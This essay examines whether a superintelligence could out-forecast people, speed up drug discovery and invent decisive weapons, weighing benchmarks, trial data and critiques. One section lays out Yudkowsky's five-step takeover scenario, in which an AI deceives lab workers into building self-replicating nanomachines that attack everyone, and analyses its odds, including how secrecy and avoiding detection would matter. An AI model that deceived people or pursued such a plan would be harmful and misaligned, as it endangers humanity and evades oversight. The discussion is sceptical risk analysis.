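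titotal then makes the task look easier by supposing that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The family adopted the cat from someone who had already named it, so almost nothing about the employee's personality reveals the name. No amount of reasoning can extract information that the chat doesn't contain. However, the system took part in the chat, so it could have asked about the employee's childhood pets. titotal's example is a good argument against unlimited deduction, but a system that can ask questions isn't limited to deduction.

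### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have recently become much better at forecasting ordinary news events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main test that compares them with superforecasters. Its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and from prediction platforms, including markets where people bet on events. ForecastBench originally gave each forecast a Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

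In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters were still ahead in March 2026. On market questions, they scored 80.3 and the best AI entrant scored 75.8, on a new scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

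By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

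The comparison has a serious weakness: the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The Institute estimates statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI with the superforecasters' past performance instead of with forecasters competing now. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The Institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

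*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises another problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast, so a system could do well by repeating it. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the price. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. If a system matches superforecasters on these questions, that may therefore show mainly that both rely on the market price when they should.

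Contests in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions avoid relying on an old human baseline. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters led the bots by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, so the bots showed no sign of catching up over that period. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would not pass its professionals until mid-2027.

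On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on topics including oil prices, limits on data centres and an outbreak of hantavirus. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

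The people in the Cup were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition matches. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but he now thinks they are close. Their main advantage is that they can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia.

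Some of the most striking forecasting results are weaker evidence than they look, because they could be luck. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that a founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. At fair odds, a gambler with no special skill has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake that much. But if a million people tried, about 18 might succeed by luck, and we would hear only about them.

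### Testing a prediction from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and AI forecasters provide a good test of this. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes the full prediction, which refers particularly to people who work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The evidence so far has not refuted this prediction, because it shows parity rather than superiority, and neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus Cup is limited to geopolitics. Nobody has published a large test of the best AI systems against current teams of superforecasters with tools. But the prediction is less secure than it was in 2025. AI systems have closed a clear gap within about a year, sooner than the Institute's central projection, and one person's cheap side project won the Cup.

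Parity between people and AI could mean two things. If both are close to the limit of what anyone can know about these events, AI scores should soon level off, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies. If people were never close to that limit, AI should keep improving and surpass them. The planned human forecasts will help distinguish these possibilities, as long as the comparison separates geopolitical questions from the rest. The comparison also needs a definition of a simple tool, since superforecasters already use AI for research, and a team that adopted an AI system's forecasts could never score much worse than that system.

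Even if AI clearly beat human forecasters, the result would apply only to questions like the ones in the test. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. AI forecasters may also be worse at conditional questions, which ask what would happen if someone took a particular action. Anyone who wants to use forecasts to choose a policy needs good answers to these questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

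### Steering instead of predicting

When Heninger and Johnson posted *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong, several readers pointed out that an agent can often choose a plan that doesn't depend on what can't be predicted. People put roofs on houses instead of trying to forecast every rainy day. Heninger describes professional pinball players doing much the same thing when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that returns it.

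An agent that can't avoid the chaotic part may be able to keep correcting for it. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The remaining error would grow fivefold, to 0.5 millimetres, before the next nudge reduced it again. The machine could do this for a thousand bounces, although it could not predict even four bounces ahead without corrections.

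How often it has to correct depends on the same formula as the prediction horizon. If the agent can tolerate an error of ε, the delay between measuring and correcting must be shorter than

(1/λ) ln(ε/δ)

One reader objected that no agent can control anything beyond its ability to predict. That is true in the sense that the agent must be able to predict as far as its next correction, but it doesn't have to predict the whole path in advance.

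Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has large effects later. In the 1980s NASA used small amounts of leftover fuel and the moon's gravity to send an old spacecraft to a comet tens of millions of kilometres away. The engineers knew its position and the laws of motion extremely well, and could correct its course on the way. Nobody can measure the atmosphere that precisely or control it nearly as well.

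Feedback is much less useful when results arrive slowly. A change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect, and by then the economy may have changed for other reasons. Feedback doesn't help at all with a one-time, irreversible decision, or when people need the forecast itself. For example, a city deciding whether to evacuate has to know where the hurricane will go.

People can also resist the agent. If they can observe and react faster than it can, they can undo its effects before these build up, even if they are less intelligent. They can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. A person who plays rock, paper, scissors truly at random will on average win as often as they lose against any opponent, including a superintelligence. But in most contests some choices are better than others, so choosing at random is usually a bad strategy.

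Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because a manipulator would have to predict their responses. One reader replied that ordinary people manipulate each other all the time. That reader is right about many kinds of manipulation. A fraudster can send the same message to a million people, wait to see who answers, and adjust the next message to each reply, without predicting what any particular person will do. Controlling one chosen person for years would be harder, especially if the manipulator needed regular contact to correct for the unexpected. Another reader thought that, if such contact were needed, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear the person's mind.

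## How quickly could it produce new medicines?

Feedback is especially slow in medicine. A compound that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for patients, and doctors can take years to find out. The experimental bottleneck is the limit on how fast discoveries can be made because real-world tests take time. Most disagreements about how soon a superintelligent system could cure diseases are about how much this limit would slow it down.

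### Amodei's case

Amodei names five things that can hold back progress however intelligent a system is: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living things, human constraints such as regulation, and the laws of physics. He still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress to fit into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace.

Amodei guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR since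 the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. And since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, AI researchers could work on many at once.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks that greater intelligence would speed up discovery, because much of the early delay was a wait for data. Japanese scientists noticed its repeated sequences in 1987, but the stretches of DNA between the repeats come from viruses, and they were hard to recognise before databases held enough viral genomes. Three groups recognised them in 2005, an experiment confirmed the defence system in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Greater intelligence might have greatly shortened the seven years from 2005 to 2012. When the same people make several discoveries, that may also reflect better-funded laboratories, which give them more attempts.

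Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if each project has a fixed delay, because running more projects in parallel produces more results per decade without bringing the first result any sooner.

Amodei's later statements mostly concern when the 5 to 10 years might begin, and the two below leave his original estimate unchanged. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases was possible, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

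### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best candidate in cells and animals. In phase I, they give it to a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety and find a suitable dose. In phase II, they test whether it seems to work in up to a few hundred patients, and in phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

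The first two rows below use estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The other rows use averages for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

| Stage | Duration | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Cell and animal tests | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
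| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The whole process takes about 16 years, and discovery accounts for less than a third of it. Multiplying the last four percentages gives an approval rate of about 8% for drugs that enter human trials. Phase II has the lowest pass rate. Drugs often fail there because the target matters less in patients than researchers had hoped.

### What instant discovery would save

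Suppose a somewhat faster programme takes 12 years, with 4 years of discovery and 8 years of tests and review. If a superintelligence made discovery *s* times as fast and changed nothing else, then

speed-up of the whole programme = 12 / (8 + 4/*s*)

If discovery were ten times as fast, the whole process of developing a medicine would be only 1.43 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the 8 years of tests and review would remain.

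Something close to instant discovery has already happened. In January 2020 the company Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December, so testing and production took up nearly all of those eleven months. (The quick design also relied on years of earlier research into related viruses.)

Developing one drug faster is different from producing more drugs a year. If *N* candidates enter testing each year and a share *p* of them succeed, approvals eventually settle at *N* × *p* a year, however long the tests take. The table assumes 100 candidates a year and counts only medicines from projects that begin after the system arrives.

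| Discovery | Tests and review | Success rate | Approvals in first 10 years | Approvals in first 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 8% | 0 | 144 |
| instant | 8 years | 8% | 16 | 176 |
| instant | 4 years | 8% | 48 | 208 |
| instant | 8 years | 24% | 48 | 528 |
| instant | 1 year | 24% | 216 | 696 |

Halving the length of the tests would lead to 48 approvals in the first ten years, and so would tripling the success rate. After thirty years, the higher success rate would have produced more than twice as many medicines as the shorter tests. But it would not help a patient who has five years to live, because the first approval would still be eight years away.

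The last row uses Amodei's figure of about one year from start to finish for a drug that works very well. If testing took eight years, only drugs discovered in the first two years could reach patients within ten, so his timetable depends heavily on faster trials. But he is predicting progress in biology as well as approvals, and a cure could exist before anyone had proved that it works. He concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan in this period without knowing it yet.

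A higher success rate is a realistic goal. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. A superintelligence could presumably find more such evidence in existing data. But it could raise an 8% success rate by a factor of 12.5 at most, to 100%.

### How much better guesses help

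Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned this kind of limit into a general model. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated researchers who choose one hypothesis at a time and test it. With probability β, a researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a share *r* of the hypotheses are productive. So

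chance that the next test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × *r*

If two researchers' tests take equally long, the more intelligent one succeeds more often by a factor of

(β_high + (1 − β_high) × *r*) / (β_low + (1 − β_low) × *r*)

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a perfect one has a β of 1. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the perfect researcher succeeds 1.8 times as often, because guessing already works well. The advantage rises to 5.3 times if one in ten is productive and to 9.2 times if one in a hundred is. It cannot exceed β_high/β_low, which is 10 here.

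This ceiling depends on the value of β chosen for ordinary researchers. Using 0.001 instead of 0.1 would raise it from 10 to 1,000, and nobody has measured β for real scientists. Even a ceiling of 10 is compatible with Amodei's tenfold acceleration, as long as the tests are quick enough.

Luuk also simulated how long the search would take. A test took 1 unit of time in a digital setting, such as software, and 100 units in a physical one. The perfect researcher finished in 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. If a unit were a day, those times would be about nine days and two and a half years.

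These figures depend on the assumption that intelligence can't change how long a test takes. The perfect researcher needed time for about nine tests in both settings, so most of the gap comes from making physical tests 100 times as long. If a more intelligent system could also run each physical test ten times as fast, the 902 units would fall to about 90. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, and it illustrates well why better guesses can't remove the wait for results, but it can't establish how long that wait has to be.

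### Running more tests at once

The simplest way around the bottleneck is to test many hypotheses at the same time. If one of 100 hypotheses is right, finding it takes about 50 rounds on average when testing one at a time, but only one round when testing them all at once. This requires more equipment but no extra intelligence.

Automated laboratories already do this for some experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making one test protein by about 40%. It ran only six rounds of experiments because GPT-5 needed the results of each round to plan the next.

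Trials in people are much harder to multiply, because each one needs its own patients, doctors and money. If 12 drugs each had an independent 8% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked. But drugs for the same disease often act on the same target, so if the target is wrong, they all fail.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty argues that slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, and that today's models can't predict even some simple results. For example, the only reliable way to tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* is to try it. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week.

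Some of these delays have little to do with the question a biologist is asking, so it may be possible to remove them. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, and growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, or 10 hours. McCarty suggests using a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes and would reach a billion cells in less than 5 hours. Human cells divide about once a day, so the same growth would take about a month.

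McCarty doubts that robots will soon take over most laboratory work, because biologists have to repeat and troubleshoot experiments so often. He quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and it took six months to discover that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. A robot working alone would have to detect an oily film without being told to look for it. A superintelligence might well do so, provided it had the right sensors.

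### Better experiments and shorter trials

Research that Anthropic published in November 2026 gives direct evidence that AI can shorten a physical test. Its biologists were studying vaults, hollow protein structures of unknown function that are common in animal cells, and used its model Claude to look for related proteins in bacteria and viruses. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Claude helped reduce the time needed to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes. Claude also built a structural model from microscope images in 34 hours instead of several weeks.

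The biologists still had to grow bacteria and see which proteins formed vaults. Of the 44 genes they chose with Claude's help, 15 yielded proteins that they could purify, and 7 of those formed vault-like particles. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from the effect of the company's money. The results are in a preprint that independent experts have not yet reviewed.

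Better drugs can make trials smaller too. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. A standard rule of thumb supports him:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread among patients / average benefit)²

If a drug's benefit is a fifth of the standard deviation of the outcome, a trial needs about 400 patients in each group. If the benefit equals the standard deviation, 16 per group are enough. But a drug's effectiveness doesn't make rare harms easier to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients. If a side effect takes two years to appear, they also have to follow patients for that long to find it.

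Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by using a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The amount of HIV in the blood is a good surrogate, and it allowed doctors to judge new AIDS drugs within months. Other surrogates have been badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers later tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

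A superintelligence might find much better surrogates by working out how a disease causes harm. To confirm that a new surrogate predicts survival, researchers would need records of patients whose outcomes they already know, or a trial long enough to measure survival. Good records exist for many common diseases, but they might be a poor guide to a treatment that works in an entirely new way.

Regulators could also speed up approval, though reviewing the results takes only 1.3 of the 10.5 years between the start of phase I and approval. Removing the review entirely would make the process about 1.14 times as fast. Letting the phases overlap would save more time, as it did for COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. People received the two doses three or four weeks apart, so that would have left about a month after the second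 dose to see whether the vaccines worked. Approving them that quickly would have saved many lives, but a rule that lenient would also let through some vaccines that turned out to be useless or harmful.

### Drugs that AI has helped to design

The drug rentosertib shows what faster discovery has achieved so far. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which it chose in early 2021.

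In a phase IIa trial that Insilico and its collaborators published in 2025, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses of a drug for 12 weeks. Among those on the highest dose, the amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, while it fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. These two groups had only 18 and 17 patients. The difference was about 119 millilitres, with a margin of error of roughly 130, so it could be due to chance.

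The first patient in the phase III trial received the drug in September 2026. The trial will give 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. In a release from Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial's lead doctor said that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase III under favourable conditions. Approval would then come in late 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after work on the target began. If discovery had taken the usual 4.5 years, the total would have been thirteen or fourteen years. By this estimate, AI made the whole process about 1.3 times as fast, assuming the drug works.

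Insilico calls this the first phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. Other computer-designed drugs have got further. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which chemists found with the help of physical simulations and machine learning, succeeded in phase III trials in 2025.

In the best-known count of AI-designed drugs, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase I, or 88% compared with the usual 52%. If the later stages kept their usual success rates, about 13% of these drugs would reach patients instead of 8%. In phase II, however, only 4 of 10 had succeeded. With so few drugs, the true phase II success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the phase II result doesn't show that AI is better at finding drugs that work.

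Early trial results can also look better than later ones. The company Recursion used AI to find a new use for an existing molecule, as a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. It abandoned the drug in 2025 after longer observation failed to confirm the promising trends in its phase II trial.

Anthropic's own experiments have mostly concerned the stages before human trials. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude, with little human involvement, designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, and that more than 20% of the designs worked. The rate varied from 0% for one target to 90% for another. Two outside laboratories ran the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Many drugs must attach to a target to work, but attaching doesn't show that a protein is safe or treats anything.

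In July 2026 Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that used Claude to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that in less than 18 months Mithril got a promising result in mice with a rare muscular dystrophy. Seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But the researchers did not assign the mice at random, and they measured the treated group at least four months after the untreated group, and the colony had moved in between. Claude also made mistakes, and at least three reached the outside laboratories in emails that people had edited before sending.

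Claude could summarise a 341-page report on antibody production in under eight minutes, but the mice still had to grow for about six weeks before anyone could test their strength. Anthropic says the obstacles to faster drug development occur throughout the process.

### The enzyme dispute

Amodei's argument depends more on new tools like CRISPR than on individual drugs, and in September 2026 his company, Anthropic, announced what might be an early step towards such a tool. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude found a previously unknown group of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the enzymes' genes, which occur in very large viruses that infect bacteria. Each gene lies beside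 a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units of about 200 letters each.

The biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of these enzymes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours, collected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One copy detected the repeats. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

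Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work, but for the past three years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", and he worries that Anthropic used his group's information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work, that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

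Both accounts could be true. Many groups search the same public databases, so two of them could easily find the same enzymes independently. Yoon and colleagues point to transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA and recognises the odd repeats. The transcripts are evidence that nobody pointed out the repeats during the search, but they can't rule out that Claude's training had prepared it to notice them. Mestre has since raised a similar concern about the vault research, because he had also used Claude to write a program that models how such proteins assemble. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its analysis. Nobody outside the company has been able to check Claude's training data.

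If the Copenhagen account is right, people had already made the discovery, and Anthropic's search is evidence of speed rather than of an ability that people lack. That speed also applies only to the first step toward a medicine. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, although Amodei wrote that he suspected a possible new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. The first CRISPR medicine won approval in 2023, 36 years after scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences.

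## Could it invent decisive weapons, and does the case for catastrophe depend on that?

A weapon doesn't have to pass safety trials or satisfy a regulator, so a superintelligence might develop one faster than it could develop a medicine. But the need for experiments would still limit its speed, because someone would have to build the weapon and find out whether it worked. People who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether their argument depends on such a weapon.

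### A scenario meant as a minimum

Yudkowsky's best-known account of how a superintelligence could kill everyone is in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. It relies on the kind of molecular machines that Drexler and Smalley argued about, and in outline it has five steps:

1. The system gets onto the internet and orders custom-made biological molecules.
2. It pays or persuades someone to do the laboratory work without telling them what it is for.
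3. The molecules form a simple, microscopic factory.
4. This factory builds tougher machines, which make copies of themselves.
5. The copies spread around the world unnoticed and attack everyone at the same time.

Yudkowsky calls this plan a "lower-bound model". He argues that if a person can think of it, a more intelligent system could do at least as well, probably in a way that nobody has thought of. He chose nanotechnology because he believes existing calculations show the minimum that nanomachines could do.

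A plan sets a lower bound only if it would work. Drexler's calculations cover the finished machines, not how to build them starting from biological molecules. Yudkowsky recalls critics doubting that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 is a fair reply to those critics, but predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing new proteins that assemble themselves into a factory.

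### Getting it right without experiments

titotal objects that every step would have to work almost without experiments. The system would need accurate models of the people it deceives, the first factory, the machines that factory builds, the human body in all its variety, and conditions all over the planet. titotal guesses that the deception would be easy, since AI can already pass for a person in short exchanges. Designing the first factory would probably take experiments, and so would making a weapon that works on everyone. titotal puts the chance that at least one step is infeasible at more than 99%.

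That number is a personal guess, as titotal says. The argument about experiments is more useful. In Yudkowsky's scenario, everything could happen within days or weeks. Experiments might make a hard step possible, but they would also make the plan slower and easier to discover. The system might have to rent a building, hire staff and invent a cover story, and any failed test could alert someone.

Yudkowsky uses a similar argument against human engineers. He thinks people are likely to fail at making a superintelligence safe because they have to succeed on the "first critical try", whereas scientists normally solve hard problems after many failed attempts. If complex engineering rarely works the first time, that is also a reason to doubt that a superintelligence's first nanofactory would work. He can reply that the system would be much more intelligent than the engineers, and that its failures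 need not be fatal, because a failed experiment would only delay it unless somebody noticed.

### An attempt to build the machines

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into what happened when people tried to make machines like Drexler's. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, planned to build objects out of diamond and similar materials by pressing molecules into place. It expected to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

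As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Pulling the atoms off again took less energy than leaving them there, and the better of two versions of the tool failed four times out of five. A later simulation found that the tool worked every time, though titotal doubts this. The two simulations disagree so much that an experiment is needed to settle whether the step works.

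Only one group in the collaboration, Moriarty's team at Nottingham, did experiments. The team spent ten months working with diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without clear images, they could not have told whether an atom was in the right place. They then moved to silicon and used mechanical force to operate a molecular-scale switch. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

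The project was small and short of money, so its failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but it illustrates a practical obstacle that theorists could easily miss. titotal expects such factories to take at least 60 years at the current pace, if they ever work. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal added that the investigation concerned one proposed weapon and was not meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

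### How a chain multiplies down

A plan that needs several steps can be unlikely to succeed even if each step probably works. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is the product of their separate chances.

| Chance that each step works | All 5 steps work | All 10 steps work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

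These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the chance of any step in Yudkowsky's scenario.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also misleading if the steps aren't independent. A system that could design the first factory would probably be good at designing the next one too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is capable enough to make each step work 95% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is so limited that each step works only 5% of the time. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five work is about 39%, compared with the 3% you would get by multiplying.

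Being able to try again matters just as much. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, allowing three tries at each step raises the chance of completing all five from 3% to 51%. If every try also has a 10% chance of being noticed, and being noticed ends the plan, the chance of completing all five falls to about 23%. titotal's objection is strongest when experiments are slow or easy to detect.

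### How alternative routes multiply up

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a superintelligence would not be limited to one plan. If *m* independent routes each have a chance *q* of working, then

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If 20 independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, there is a 46% chance that at least one works.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an argument of this kind in the comments on titotal's investigation. He guessed that a million superintelligences working for a few years would have about a 50% chance of producing some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance of producing one made from diamond-like materials. Even if diamond is the best material in theory, he thought, a good enough alternative would probably take far less research. His two figures are consistent. For example, if 14 independent kinds of factory each had a 5%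 chance of working, there would be a 51% chance that at least one worked.

This calculation fails if every route depends on the same condition. Suppose all 20 routes need the system to keep its work secret, and it has a 10% chance of doing so. Each route can still have a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of them works can't be more than 10%. Having many routes also helps less if the first failure exposes the system. It would then get only one attempt, and would have to know in advance which route to choose.

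A sceptic can argue that a plan with many steps will probably fail because the probabilities of the steps multiply. To calculate this, the sceptic needs to know how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded, how many tries the system gets, and whether it could replace a failed step with something else. Someone who argues that the system has many possible routes and needs only one to work has to identify routes that really differ, give a reason to think each has some chance, and work out what they have in common. Neither side has this information for a superintelligence.

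*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* points out that people who expect a catastrophe rely on many lines of evidence, not one deductive chain. But having several reasons to believe in a danger doesn't mean there are several ways it could happen. For example, ten arguments that a superintelligence would be hostile would not identify a way for it to defeat humanity.

Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed mainly about experiments. titotal thought that building a specialised automated laboratory would need people and would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year, or a couple of years, if the superintelligences had an obedient nation working for them. titotal replied that somebody in that nation would reveal the plan. Kokotajlo wasn't assuming that the work would be secret, and a leak would matter less if it wasn't. But a system that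 openly controls a country already has enormous power, so in that scenario nanotechnology would be more a result of gaining power than the way to gain it.

### From a design to a working weapon

Past weapons programmes show how far a design can be from a working weapon. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published information. Within three years they had a design that experts thought would probably work, but they didn't have to build it. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy in 1945 and tested a close copy in 1949. Much of the delay came from having to produce the nuclear material.

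Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. After interviewing nuclear weapon designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded in a 1995 study that the work depended so much on judgement passed from one designer to another that the ability to design weapons could disappear if a generation stopped practising. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found a similar problem in state biological weapons programmes. In the Soviet Union, a new plant took years to reproduce a weapon that scientists elsewhere had already developed, even with help from experienced staff.

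The need for tacit knowledge would probably hold back a superintelligence less than it holds back people, because a superintelligence could copy a skill from one robot to every similar one. But the first robot would still need practice with real materials.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with laboratory work that has both medical and military uses. They gave 153 people with very little experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, with safety training but no technical teaching. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

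This doesn't show whether AI helped or hurt, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference, but it probably didn't triple the success rate. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

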